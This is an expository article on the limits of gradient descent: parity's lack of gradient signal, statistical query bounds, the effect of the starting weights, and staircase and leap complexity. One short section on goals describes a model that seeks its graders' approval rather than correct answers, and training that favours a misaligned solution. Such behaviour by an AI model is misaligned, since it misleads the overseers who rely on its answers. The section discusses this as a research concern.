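# Which algorithms gradient descent can reach and which it systematically avoids

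## What does it mean for gradient descent to reach an algorithm?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called *weights*. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers to produce another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds more weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The values of the weights determine the network's output for every input.

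Engineers rarely set the weights by hand. They train them, nearly always with some form of *gradient descent*. Training starts from random weights and needs a *loss*, written L(w), which measures how badly the network does with weights w, averaged over examples with known answers. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. One step of training moves all the weights a little way downhill:

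w ← w − η∇L(w)

The step size η is a small positive number, and training repeats the step thousands or millions of times. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples instead of the full training set.

For example, Lee (2026) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*. The input is two strings of 113 digits, each all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the number. The output is 113 scores, and the highest is the network's answer. The loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. Lee used 40% of the 12,769 possible questions for training and the rest for testing. Each network has about 285,000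 weights, and the training procedure contains nothing about addition and adjusts the weights using only the slopes of the loss.

Training changes a network's weights, but people usually care about the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named the link between the two the *parameter-function map*. It takes each setting of the weights to the input-output function the network computes. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function; *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists this and other symmetries. The map is also very uneven. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions,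 and checked that it could express almost all of them. When they drew weights at random, some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others.

### A function is not yet an algorithm

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. For example, addition modulo 5, where 3 + 4 gives 2, has only 25 possible input pairs. One network could implement a lookup table. It would have a hidden neuron for each pair that outputs 1 on that pair and 0 on the other 24, with a connection from that neuron to the right answer.

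Another network could do the sum, with three hidden neurons. Write s for a + b, and let the neurons compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 4) and ReLU(s − 5). Then the combination

r = ReLU(s) − 5·ReLU(s − 4) + 5·ReLU(s − 5)

equals s when s is 4 or less, and s − 5 when s is 5 or more. (For 3 + 4 it gives 7 − 15 + 10 = 2.) If the output layer gives each candidate answer k the score 2kr − k², the highest score falls on k = r.

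The two networks agree on all 25 questions, but they respond differently to damage. Deleting one hidden neuron from the table removes the answer to exactly one question. Deleting the ReLU(s − 4) neuron from the other network makes it wrong on all ten questions whose sum reaches 5, while its other fifteen answers stay correct. The networks also differ if the training examples leave out 3 + 4, because a table built from the remaining 24 examples has no entry for that question, while the rule still gives 2.

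Something like this happens in trained networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of a few hidden units with the activity a different input would have caused, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the answer switch to match that input more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

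Counting units is a coarse way to compare algorithms, though. A network that stores "odd or even" across three units may be running the same algorithm as one that uses two. A single network can also fit several descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a small network for *exclusive or*, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four of 56 candidate logic formulas map onto that network equally validly. So a network does not always have a single definite algorithm. The safest claims are about differences that would show up if the network were damaged or given inputs that training left out.

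### Four questions about one algorithm

It is easy to run together four separate questions about a network and an algorithm.

An algorithm is *expressible* if some setting of the network's weights carries it out, and the way to prove that is to write the weights down. AI agents now do this routinely. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write the weights of transformers (the architecture behind current language models) directly in code, with no training allowed. The 13 algorithmic tasks included sorting, multiplication and edit distance. All 26 runs with the strongest model, Opus 5.5, reached 100% accuracy, and the smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the agent used Euclid's method of repeated subtraction.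 It wrote a block of three ReLU neurons that replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), and applied the block 1,000 times. The network is exact on three-digit inputs, the only ones tested, but may fail on larger numbers.

Gradient descent can reach an algorithm from a random start only if the gradients point, at least on average, in a useful direction. This can fail for *parity*, the task of deciding whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, because the gradient can be almost the same whichever bits are chosen.

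If someone sets a network's weights to carry out an explicit algorithm and then trains the network further in the ordinary way, the training generally does not preserve the algorithm, according to *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026). The architecture keeps the algorithm's outline, but the new weights no longer have to carry out its steps.

When several algorithms fit the data equally well, we can ask whether gradient descent favors one of them. The lookup table and the rule for addition modulo 5 both reach zero error, so the data alone don't determine which one training will produce.

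A solution is *reachable* in practice if training from an ordinary random start has a fair probability of finding it within a feasible number of steps and examples. Proving that a network can express a solution does not establish that it is reachable. For example, *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks exist whose outputs have any number of holes and cavities, but notes that gradient descent may not consistently reach them.

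The best-documented gap between what a transformer can express and what gradient descent can reach comes from AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It ranks trained networks separately from those with hand-set weights, which prove that the architecture can represent addition "regardless of whether SGD would find it". In spring 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Zarechnev (2026) reduced a trained network to 57 parameters in *MicroAdder*. In October an AI agent run by Ganesan built a 5-parameter adder that passed all 10,010 tests (*Infinity Machine*, 2026).

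Zarechnev put the gap at a factor of 1.43, comparing the 57-parameter trained network with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters. Compared with the 10-parameter entry, the factor is nearly six. Both tables list only the best networks contestants have found so far, so these ratios may change, and a failure to train a 10-parameter adder would not prove that it can't be done. Zarechnev's change to the training recipe is more informative. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev filled the early training data with them and then phased them out on a fixed schedule. About one random start in ten had produced a working adder under the older recipe, and three out of three did under the new one. Three runs are few, and the network had also shrunk from 75 parameters to 74, but the improvement probably came from the new mix and order of examples rather than the lost parameter.

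### What gradient descent can converge to

Reachability depends heavily on the recipe, but in one precise sense, some recipe can reach almost any solution. Josz and Ouyang (2025), in *Reachability of gradient descent*, proved that gradient descent can converge to any local minimum (a point with no lower point nearby) of a smooth semialgebraic function, given small enough steps and a suitable start. A function is *semialgebraic* if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. The theorem also holds for a broader class of similarly well-behaved functions.

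The gradient must also be Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most a constant K times the distance between them. Each step size must be at most 1/K, and the step sizes must sum to infinity so that the process cannot stall merely because its steps shrink. Then, for any local minimum w\*, there is a starting point near w\*, but not at it, from which the weights converge to w\* while staying close to it.

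The proof runs training backwards. Josz and Ouyang take a series of points closer and closer to w\*, each with a slightly higher loss than w\*, and undo gradient steps from each one until the path is a fixed small distance from w\*. This is possible with step sizes below 1/K because every point then has exactly one predecessor. The backward paths all end on one small sphere, so some of their endpoints must converge to a limit, and that limit is the starting point they need. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality bounds how far a descending path can travel for a given drop in loss, which keeps the forward path from drifting away.

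The limit on the step size cannot be relaxed. Josz and Ouyang's example is a curve equal to x²/2 for positive x and −x²/2 for negative x, for which K is 1. The curve is flat at zero, and gradient descent with small steps converges there from the right. A step size above 1 moves the point to the negative side, where every further step moves it farther from zero. The theorem for smooth functions does not cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, but a second version covers functions with kinks if the step size is constant and small enough.

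This result is weaker than it sounds, because the suitable start is right next to the solution, so choosing it would require already knowing the answer. The theorem also covers saddle points, which are minima along some directions and maxima along others, even though training almost never ends at one. For example, gradient descent on x² − y² converges to the saddle at the origin if it starts exactly on the line y = 0. From any other start, however close to the line, y moves further from zero at every step. A randomly drawn start has probability zero of being on the line.

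Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, strengthened arguments of this kind for realistic networks, including ones with ReLU. They proved that, for almost every step size, a gradient step never maps a set of starts with positive probability into a set of probability zero. Almost every start therefore misses the saddles and unstable minima, provided those points form a set of probability zero. For networks with more weights than examples, which is the usual case, the proofs that this condition holds cover smooth activation functions but not yet ReLU. They also found a setting, for a network with two weights, in which the minima stable under full gradient descent and those stable under SGD do not overlap.

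So "gradient descent avoids this algorithm" is a claim about ordinary starts, step sizes and budgets. It is not a claim that convergence is impossible, and without some statement of the recipe it does not mean much. There are several distinct ways for training to miss a solution:

- There is no signal, because at an ordinary start the gradient is nearly the same whichever algorithm is the right one.
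- There is a stuck point on the way, such as a poor local minimum or a long flat stretch, where small steps stop lowering the loss.
- The solution is not a minimum of the objective, so training would leave it even if it started there.
- The solution is too sharp for the step size: as Lee notes, a step of size η is stable only while the largest curvature of the loss stays below 2/η.
- A rival comes first, fits the examples, and leaves too little loss to push the weights anywhere else.

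The right fix depends on which of these problems is present. A smaller step size can make a solution reachable if it was too sharp for a larger step, but it can't supply a missing signal. More varied examples can reveal where a rival algorithm fails, as 3 + 4 would for a lookup table that lacks that sum.

### Why this bears on goals

Developers shape a model's goals by training it on examples of good behaviour, but more than one goal can produce the same behaviour on those examples. A model that tries to give correct answers and a model that tries to give answers its graders will approve of behave alike wherever the graders are right. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is general. Networks with equal performance in training can work in essentially different ways inside, and so behave differently in new situations. The paper therefore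 considers standard testing insufficient to assure safety. It also describes how training could favour a simple but misaligned solution over the intended one when data are limited, even if the intended one fits the data better. The mathematics behind this last claim describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by its fit to the data and its prior probability. SGD does not do this, at least not explicitly, and how closely the solutions it finds match such a learner's is still an open question.

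## Which functions give gradient descent no signal?

Parity is the standard example of a function that a small network can express but gradient descent usually can't find. Write each of n input bits as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, and choose a set S of positions. The parity function multiplies the bits in S:

χ<sub>S</sub>(x) = ∏<sub>i∈S</sub> x<sub>i</sub>

The parity of a chosen set S of bits is −1 if S holds an odd number of ones and +1 if the number is even. The learner gets random strings of bits, each labeled with its parity over S, and has to predict the parity of new strings. A neural network can easily express this rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives weights for a network with one hidden layer that computes any parity exactly, using one more ReLU neuron than there are bits in S. The parity depends only on the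 sum of the chosen bits, so the neurons only have to make the output zigzag between −1 and +1 as the sum rises.

### The gradient calculation

Let h(x) be the network's output, and let E stand for the average over all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs. With the squared loss ½E[(h(x) − χ<sub>S</sub>(x))²], the slope of the loss with respect to a single weight w is

E[h(x) · ∂h/∂w] − E[χ<sub>S</sub>(x) · ∂h/∂w]

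Only the second term depends on S. It is the correlation between the target parity and the network's sensitivity to that weight.

Any two different parities have zero correlation. Their product is itself a parity, over the bits that belong to just one of the two sets, and a product of fair ±1 coins averages to zero. Every parity also has a mean square of 1. The 2<sup>n</sup> parities therefore work like perpendicular axes of unit length in the space of functions on n bits. By Parseval's theorem, a many-dimensional version of Pythagoras, a function's squared correlations with all the parities add up to the function's own mean square. Applying this to ∂h/∂w and dividing by the number of parities gives

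mean over S of (E[χ<sub>S</sub>(x) · ∂h/∂w])² = E[(∂h/∂w)²] / 2<sup>n</sup>

This calculation assumes nothing about the network, so extra layers or neurons do not help. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a general version. For any family of mutually uncorrelated targets, the variance of the gradient across the family is at most a constant divided by the number of targets. The constant depends on how sensitive the network is to its weights. The result covers the squared loss and common classification losses.

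With n = 100, the signal's typical size is 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, times that of ∂h/∂w. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it can barely register a difference that small, and networks often train in much less precise formats. Sampling adds more error, because an average over B random examples has a relative error of about 1/√B. The signal would stand out only with about 2<sup>100</sup> examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

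An algorithm that works with individual examples can solve the same task almost at once. If the bits are written as zeros and ones, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns record which positions belong to S. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds S as soon as the examples contain n independent equations. When n = 100, a set of 110 random examples is sufficient more than 99.9% of the time. However, a single wrong label can ruin the solution.

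Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also used gradient descent to train a network on a random parity of n bits. The network had a hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, more than enough to express any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

Even so, a nearly constant average gradient does not prove that SGD must fail. According to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random examples. The information disappears only when those gradients are averaged.

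### What statistical query bounds leave out

The usual proof of hardness treats gradient descent as a *statistical query* (SQ) learner, a model that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. An SQ learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the full data distribution fits this description because every entry of the gradient is an average.

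Parseval's theorem limits how much the learner can learn from one query. The label y is ±1, so any query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), and only the average of y·b(x) depends on the target. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with b. For all the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer, and it contains no information about S. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query therefore rules out at most a million of about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates, so the learner may need around 10<sup>24</sup> queries.

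This argument has two gaps as an explanation of real training. It assumes worst-case errors, whereas the errors in SGD come from random sampling. It also needs a large family of possible targets. An SQ learner can output a single fixed target, such as the parity of all n bits, without making any queries, yet ordinary networks fail on the full parity too.

The first gap can lead to wrong predictions. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a simple case in which the label is a copy of one of the n input bits and the learner must find which one. SGD on a suitable two-layer network does this in about log n steps, but an SQ bound that measures errors by Euclidean length predicts that the number of steps grows as a power of n.

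Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that how far SGD can exceed an SQ learner depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, given a model chosen for that algorithm. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD has no more power than an SQ learner, at least for models and step counts of polynomial size. With n = 100 and gradients accurate to a thousandth, the first result applies to batches of up to 124 examples and the second to batches well above five million. The theorems leave open what happens in between.

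### One fixed target

Shoshani and Shamir closed the second gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The target is a single fixed parity, which can be the parity of all n bits. The loss is the *correlation loss*, −E[h(x)·χ<sub>S</sub>(x)], which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity. Training starts from Gaussian random weights, and each step uses the exact average gradient plus a little Gaussian noise.

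The theorem applies when n is at least 30 and the size of S exceeds 72 times the logarithm of a product that includes n, the width, the noise variance and the number of steps. The loss then stays within e<sup>−|S|/18</sup> of zero, except with a probability that also shrinks exponentially in |S| if the other quantities stay moderate. Training would need exponentially many steps in |S| to make real progress.

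In the proof, the correlation between the parity and a neuron's on-off pattern determines that neuron's gradient. For random Gaussian weights with no bias, the mean square of this correlation is less than 6e<sup>−|S|/4</sup>. The gradient is much larger at some weight settings, such as when a neuron has weight 1 on every bit in S and 0 elsewhere. But because the gradient is tiny almost everywhere, the weights mostly follow the added noise, and a random walk is very unlikely to reach those settings.

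The argument needs the distribution of the weights to stay the same in all directions, so it uses the correlation loss and Gaussian noise. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a single neuron. The constants are also loose. If the starting weights and the noise have standard deviation 1, and training runs for a million steps, the theorem applies to a full parity only above roughly 2,200 bits, while training already failed at around 30 bits in the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that the same hardness holds for an extremely broad class of networks.

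Ordinary SGD is harder to analyse, since its noise depends on the data and changes along with the weights. Barzilai and Shamir dealt with that noise directly, without the SQ assumption, for targets of the form sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √n. These targets resemble parities, which also oscillate as the sum of the chosen bits changes. The theorem holds for large enough n under these conditions:

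- The inputs are Gaussian and the loss is the correlation loss.
- The network is a plain sum of m neurons, each of which applies an activation function to w·x. The activation's slope must be bounded and must not vanish on average, which allows ReLU and the sigmoid.
- The starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1/n.
- Each step uses one fresh example, and the step size is at most 1/n.

The loss then stays exponentially close to its starting value for exp(n<sup>1/3</sup>) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−n<sup>1/3</sup>). This holds even if the neurons are sine functions, in which case a single neuron with the right weights would match the target.

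Each SGD step adds a multiple of the current random input to a neuron's weights, so the weights move much like a random walk. In n dimensions, a random direction's alignment with u is only about 1/√n. At that alignment, the wave rises and falls many times across the data, so its contributions to the gradient nearly cancel and the average gradient is exponentially small. The guarantee covers exp(n<sup>1/3</sup>) steps, which is only about 22,000 for n = 1,000, although the proof works with any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3.

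### The same target from a different start

Changing the starting weights can make the full parity easy to learn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compares two starts for the same two-layer ReLU network with the same correlation loss. Gradient descent learns the parity of all n bits perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. With Gaussian hidden weights at the start, the network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. This negative result covers every parity on at least half the bits and, like Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, assumes some noise in the gradient.

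For a neuron with ±1 weights, the sum w·x equals n minus twice the number of positions where w and x disagree. The parity of that number fixes the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Each neuron's input therefore determines the answer, and the neuron's correlation with the target shrinks only like 1/√n, instead of exponentially. The output layer only has to combine the neurons with the right signs. One full gradient step on the output weights is enough if there are about n⁴ neurons, or n² if the activation is a ReLU with a cap. With Gaussian weights, w·x no longer gives the exact number of disagreements. Abbe and colleagues found that the method still works after random changes to the ±1 weights if their size is proportional to 1/n, but not if it is a large enough constant. They did not locate the threshold.

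Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved a much more general positive result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some algorithm learns a family of functions from polynomially many examples in polynomial time, then SGD can train some polynomial-size network, from suitable starting weights, to nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The starting weights can be computed in polynomial time without knowing the target. The result applies to parities.

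The construction uses batches of one example, so that each gradient can carry the details of that example into the weights. Abbe and Sandon design the network so that successive updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, which could be Gaussian elimination. It even tolerates a small amount of noise. But it breaks down with full gradients, which mix all the examples together. For large enough n, they proved, no network of polynomial size learns random parities from any start if training takes fewer than 2<sup>n/10</sup> steps and adds Gaussian noise of variance at least 2<sup>−n/10</sup> at each one. (The learning rate and the range of the gradients must also be at most 2<sup>n/10</sup>.)

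Abbe and Sandon's construction rules out any proof that SGD fails on parity for all networks and all starting weights. Nobody would train a network this way in practice, since Gaussian elimination is simpler. The construction is consistent with Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem, which assumes that rare large gradients do not dominate training. Abbe and Sandon's network violates that assumption because some of its neurons store data and then stop receiving gradients.

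Hardness therefore belongs to the combination of target, network and start, along with the batch size and the precision of the gradient.

More detailed training labels can also supply the missing signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and asked for the parity of the number of upward slopes. When trained on the final answer alone, the network learned more slowly as k grew, and for large enough k it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the correct label for each image, it learned the task within 2,500 steps. Training a transformer on written intermediate steps can help with parity for a similar reason.

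### Sparse parity and hidden progress

If only k of the n bits matter and k is small, there are far fewer candidate parities. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so the typical signal can be as large as 1.6% of the gradient's scale, compared with 0.003% for a parity drawn at random from all subsets of 30 bits. The search is still hard because a guess that gets all but one of the bits right is no more correlated with the target than any other wrong guess. Staircase functions, by contrast, contain simpler terms that training can learn first. The number of queries an SQ learner needs to find the parity grows roughly like n<sup>k</sup>.

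Ordinary networks come fairly close to that limit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. They varied the loss function, the type of random initialization and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had at least one learning rate, of the four tried, at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, and the exponent increased on larger problems.

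In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD was searching at random for the right bits, although the sudden drop makes it look that way. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples SGD drew. Beyond a certain width, adding neurons gave little further speed-up, whereas random search would benefit from many neurons searching in parallel.

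The gradient at the start of training contains a small but usable signal. For one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, an even k, and the correlation loss, the gradient on weight i depends on the correlation between χ<sub>S</sub>(x)·x<sub>i</sub> and the majority function, which records whether most of the bits are +1. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i belongs to S, because x<sub>i</sub> appears twice and cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. Majority correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so the weights on bits in S get different gradients from the others. The gap, which Barak and colleagues call a *Fourier gap*, is of order n<sup>−(k−1)/2</sup>, so about n<sup>k−1</sup> examples are enough to detect it.

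SGD amplifies this difference over many steps. To track it, Barak and colleagues plotted the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while the loss and accuracy curves were flat, and its curve looked different when they trained on random labels. The network was therefore making progress before it showed up in the loss or accuracy.

A simplified network shows why the improvement looks sudden. The input is split into k equal blocks, each with one relevant bit, and the network multiplies together one weighted sum from each block. With the correlation loss, and with all weights starting at 1, the average gradient is zero for irrelevant weights. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 3, this means dw/dt = w², whose solution is w = 1/(1 − t). If each block has 100 bits, the error is still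 about 49% at t = 0.7, because the 99 irrelevant bits in each block together still affect the weighted sum more than the relevant bit does. The error reaches zero by t = 0.99. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent near 50% error approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

The proof for ordinary ReLU networks is more limited. It requires k to be even, a special initialization with ±1 weights, and batches of more than about n<sup>k</sup> examples, although the experiments also worked with Gaussian initialization and small batches.

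*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies how wide a network must be to find a sparse parity. About k neurons are enough to express one. In the paper's model, each gradient entry can be off by up to τ, and the first layer cannot change if all the gradients come back as zero. To find the parity in this model, the network needs an *effective width* of about n<sup>k−1</sup>τ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Effective width counts how many different functions the hidden neurons compute, so near-copies of a neuron add nothing.

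If the error comes from averaging N fresh examples, τ² is about 1/N. For networks with non-negative starting weights, the effective width times N must then reach about n<sup>k−1</sup>, which is around a million for four relevant bits out of 100. An effective width of 1,000 would need about 1,000 examples, and an effective width of 10 would need about 100,000, up to constants and logarithms. Many of the neurons a network needs during the search may therefore be unnecessary once it has found the answer.

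### Hardness without bad local minima

Poor local minima need not be the reason gradient descent fails on parity. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* by studying *tree tensor networks*, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it and passes the result upwards. The combination is linear in each input separately, as the product xy is. With vectors of length two on the connections, such a network can compute any logical formula that uses each input at most once. These formulas include every parity, so full-batch gradient descent is subject to the same SQ bound as it is for ordinary networks.

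Yet for every target that the network can express, every local minimum is also a global minimum, provided that no weights with a smaller total size produce the same function. The theorem assumes the squared loss, averaged over all inputs. The condition on the weights is fairly mild, because if it holds at the start, it continues to hold throughout training with infinitesimally small steps. Even without that condition, any imperfect solution is connected to one with lower loss by a path on which the loss never rises. Furman and colleagues checked the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They also show that relaxing the assumptions arbitrarily can allow local minima that are not global.

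The remaining obstacles are saddle points, some of them extremely flat. For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues examined the network in which every entry of every node equals ½, which gives odd and even equal scores on every input. The gradient there is zero, and moving a small distance δ away can lower the loss by at most a constant times δ<sup>n/2+1</sup>. With 128 bits, the limit for a move of 0.1 is on the order of 10<sup>−65</sup>, whereas the same move at an ordinary saddle could lower the loss by something on the order of 0.01. A downhill path exists, but near the saddle it is far too shallow for gradient descent to follow in any reasonable time. Furman and colleagues did not prove that training from an ordinary random start comes close to this point, so it is still unclear how much of parity's difficulty such saddles explain.

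## When can a hard function be learned in stages?

A hard target can become easier to learn if it also contains simpler terms. Compare two functions of n input bits, each ±1, that depend on only three of them:

f(x) = x₁x₂x₃

g(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The function f is a three-bit parity, and g is the same parity plus two simpler terms. Linear methods, which fit weights to a fixed list of features, need at least on the order of n³ examples to learn either function, where n is the number of input bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that SGD on a two-layer network can learn g, but not f, from a number of examples proportional to n.

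### Climbing the staircase

Take one hidden neuron with activation function σ and an output weight of 1. While the network's output is still small, the weight w<sub>i</sub> grows at the rate

E[g(x) · σ′(w·x) · x<sub>i</sub>]

If the weights start close to zero, σ′(w·x) is nearly constant, so the rate at which each weight wᵢ changes is proportional to the correlation between g and xᵢ. Only x₁ appears in g by itself, so only w₁ grows at first.

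Once w₁ is no longer zero, the slope σ′(w·x) varies with x₁. Multiplying the term x₁x₂ by x₂ leaves x₁, which now correlates with the slope, so bit 2 has a gradient and w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₁. When both weights have grown a little, the slope also correlates with x₁x₂. Multiplying x₁x₂x₃ by x₃ leaves x₁x₂, so w₃ grows at a rate proportional to w₁w₂. If the derivatives of σ at zero all equal 1, the weights are initially w₁ ≈ t, w₂ ≈ t²/2 and w₃ ≈ t⁴/8. At t = 0.1 they are about 0.1, 0.005 and 0.00001.

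The function f = x₁x₂x₃ gives gradient descent no single variable to learn first. Multiplying f by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, so w₁ grows at a rate proportional to w₂w₃, and likewise for the other two weights. If all three start at zero, they stay there. An ordinary random start gives them a size of about 1/√n, so the products that drive their growth start at about 1/n.

Detecting that signal takes about n<sup>k−1</sup> examples, as it does for any sparse parity of k bits. With 100 input bits, that is about 10,000 examples for f, compared with about 100 for g, ignoring constants and logarithms.

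### Staircases, merged staircases and leaps

Any function of ±1 bits is a weighted sum of parities. Its *terms* are the parities whose weights are not zero.

A function has the *staircase property* if every term with two or more bits contains another term of the function with exactly one bit fewer. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues introduced the idea in *The staircase property* (2021) and tested it on 30 input bits. A five-layer ReLU network trained with SGD learned x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₁₀ almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. With the same settings, the network made no progress on x₁⋯x₁₀ alone. They also proved that networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, but only for a method that trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer.

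The *merged-staircase property* is looser. It requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit not in any earlier term. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, even though it has no terms with two or three bits. But x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds both x₂ and x₃.

In the 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to n, when the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows. The result applies to two-layer networks that see each example once, in the *mean-field* regime, where the network is very wide and each neuron contributes little to the output.

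The property isn't quite sufficient because of functions like x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this function unchanged, so within each neuron training keeps w₁ equal to w₂ and w₃ equal to w₄. The network then can't separate x₁x₃, which is in the target, from x₂x₃, which is not. Such ties are rare, and the theorem holds for almost every choice of coefficients. The activation function in the main proof is a more practical worry. It is (1 + x)<sup>L</sup> with L = 2<sup>8P</sup> for P relevant bits, so L is about 17 million for three bits. Plain staircases like g need only a smooth activation with enough non-zero derivatives at zero.

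*Leap complexity* extends the idea to larger jumps. A function's leap is the smallest number L such that its terms can be ordered with each one adding at most L new bits. Merged staircases have leap 1, and a single product of k bits has leap k. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term adds four bits.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjectured that online SGD, which uses a fresh example at every step, needs about n<sup>max(L−1, 1)</sup> steps, up to logarithmic factors. The total computing time would be about n<sup>max(L, 2)</sup>, since each step updates n weights per neuron. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favor no direction, and again it allows for exceptional coefficients. For targets on six bits, it gives these numbers of examples:

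| Target | Leap | Linear methods | Online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁⋯x₆ | 6 | at least n⁶ | n⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ | 3 | at least n⁶ | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x₆ | 1 | at least n⁶ | n |

With n = 100, adding the single term x₁x₂x₃ would reduce the cost from about ten billion examples to about ten thousand.

Abbe and colleagues proved only a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, where the definition also counts the degree in which each variable appears. The proof covers two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained one layer after the other with a cap on the size of the weights. For binary inputs, they proved a lower bound of about n<sup>L</sup> queries for *correlational* SQ learners, which can query only the average of the label times some function of the input. That bound does not directly apply to online SGD, which uses individual examples.

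Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a two-layer network can learn a single product of k bits, or k-bit parity, from about n<sup>k−1</sup> examples. This matches the lower bound in the title. They trained the network with a version of sign SGD that ignores small gradient entries and keeps only the sign of the rest. The activation function is z<sup>k</sup>, so the network's designer has to know k in advance.

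Greedy regression trees, which split the data on one variable at a time, also learn merged staircases from few examples, according to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024). But when the leap is 2 or more, they need a number of examples exponential in n. Gradient descent can still learn functions with a leap of a few bits, though this gets harder with each extra bit.

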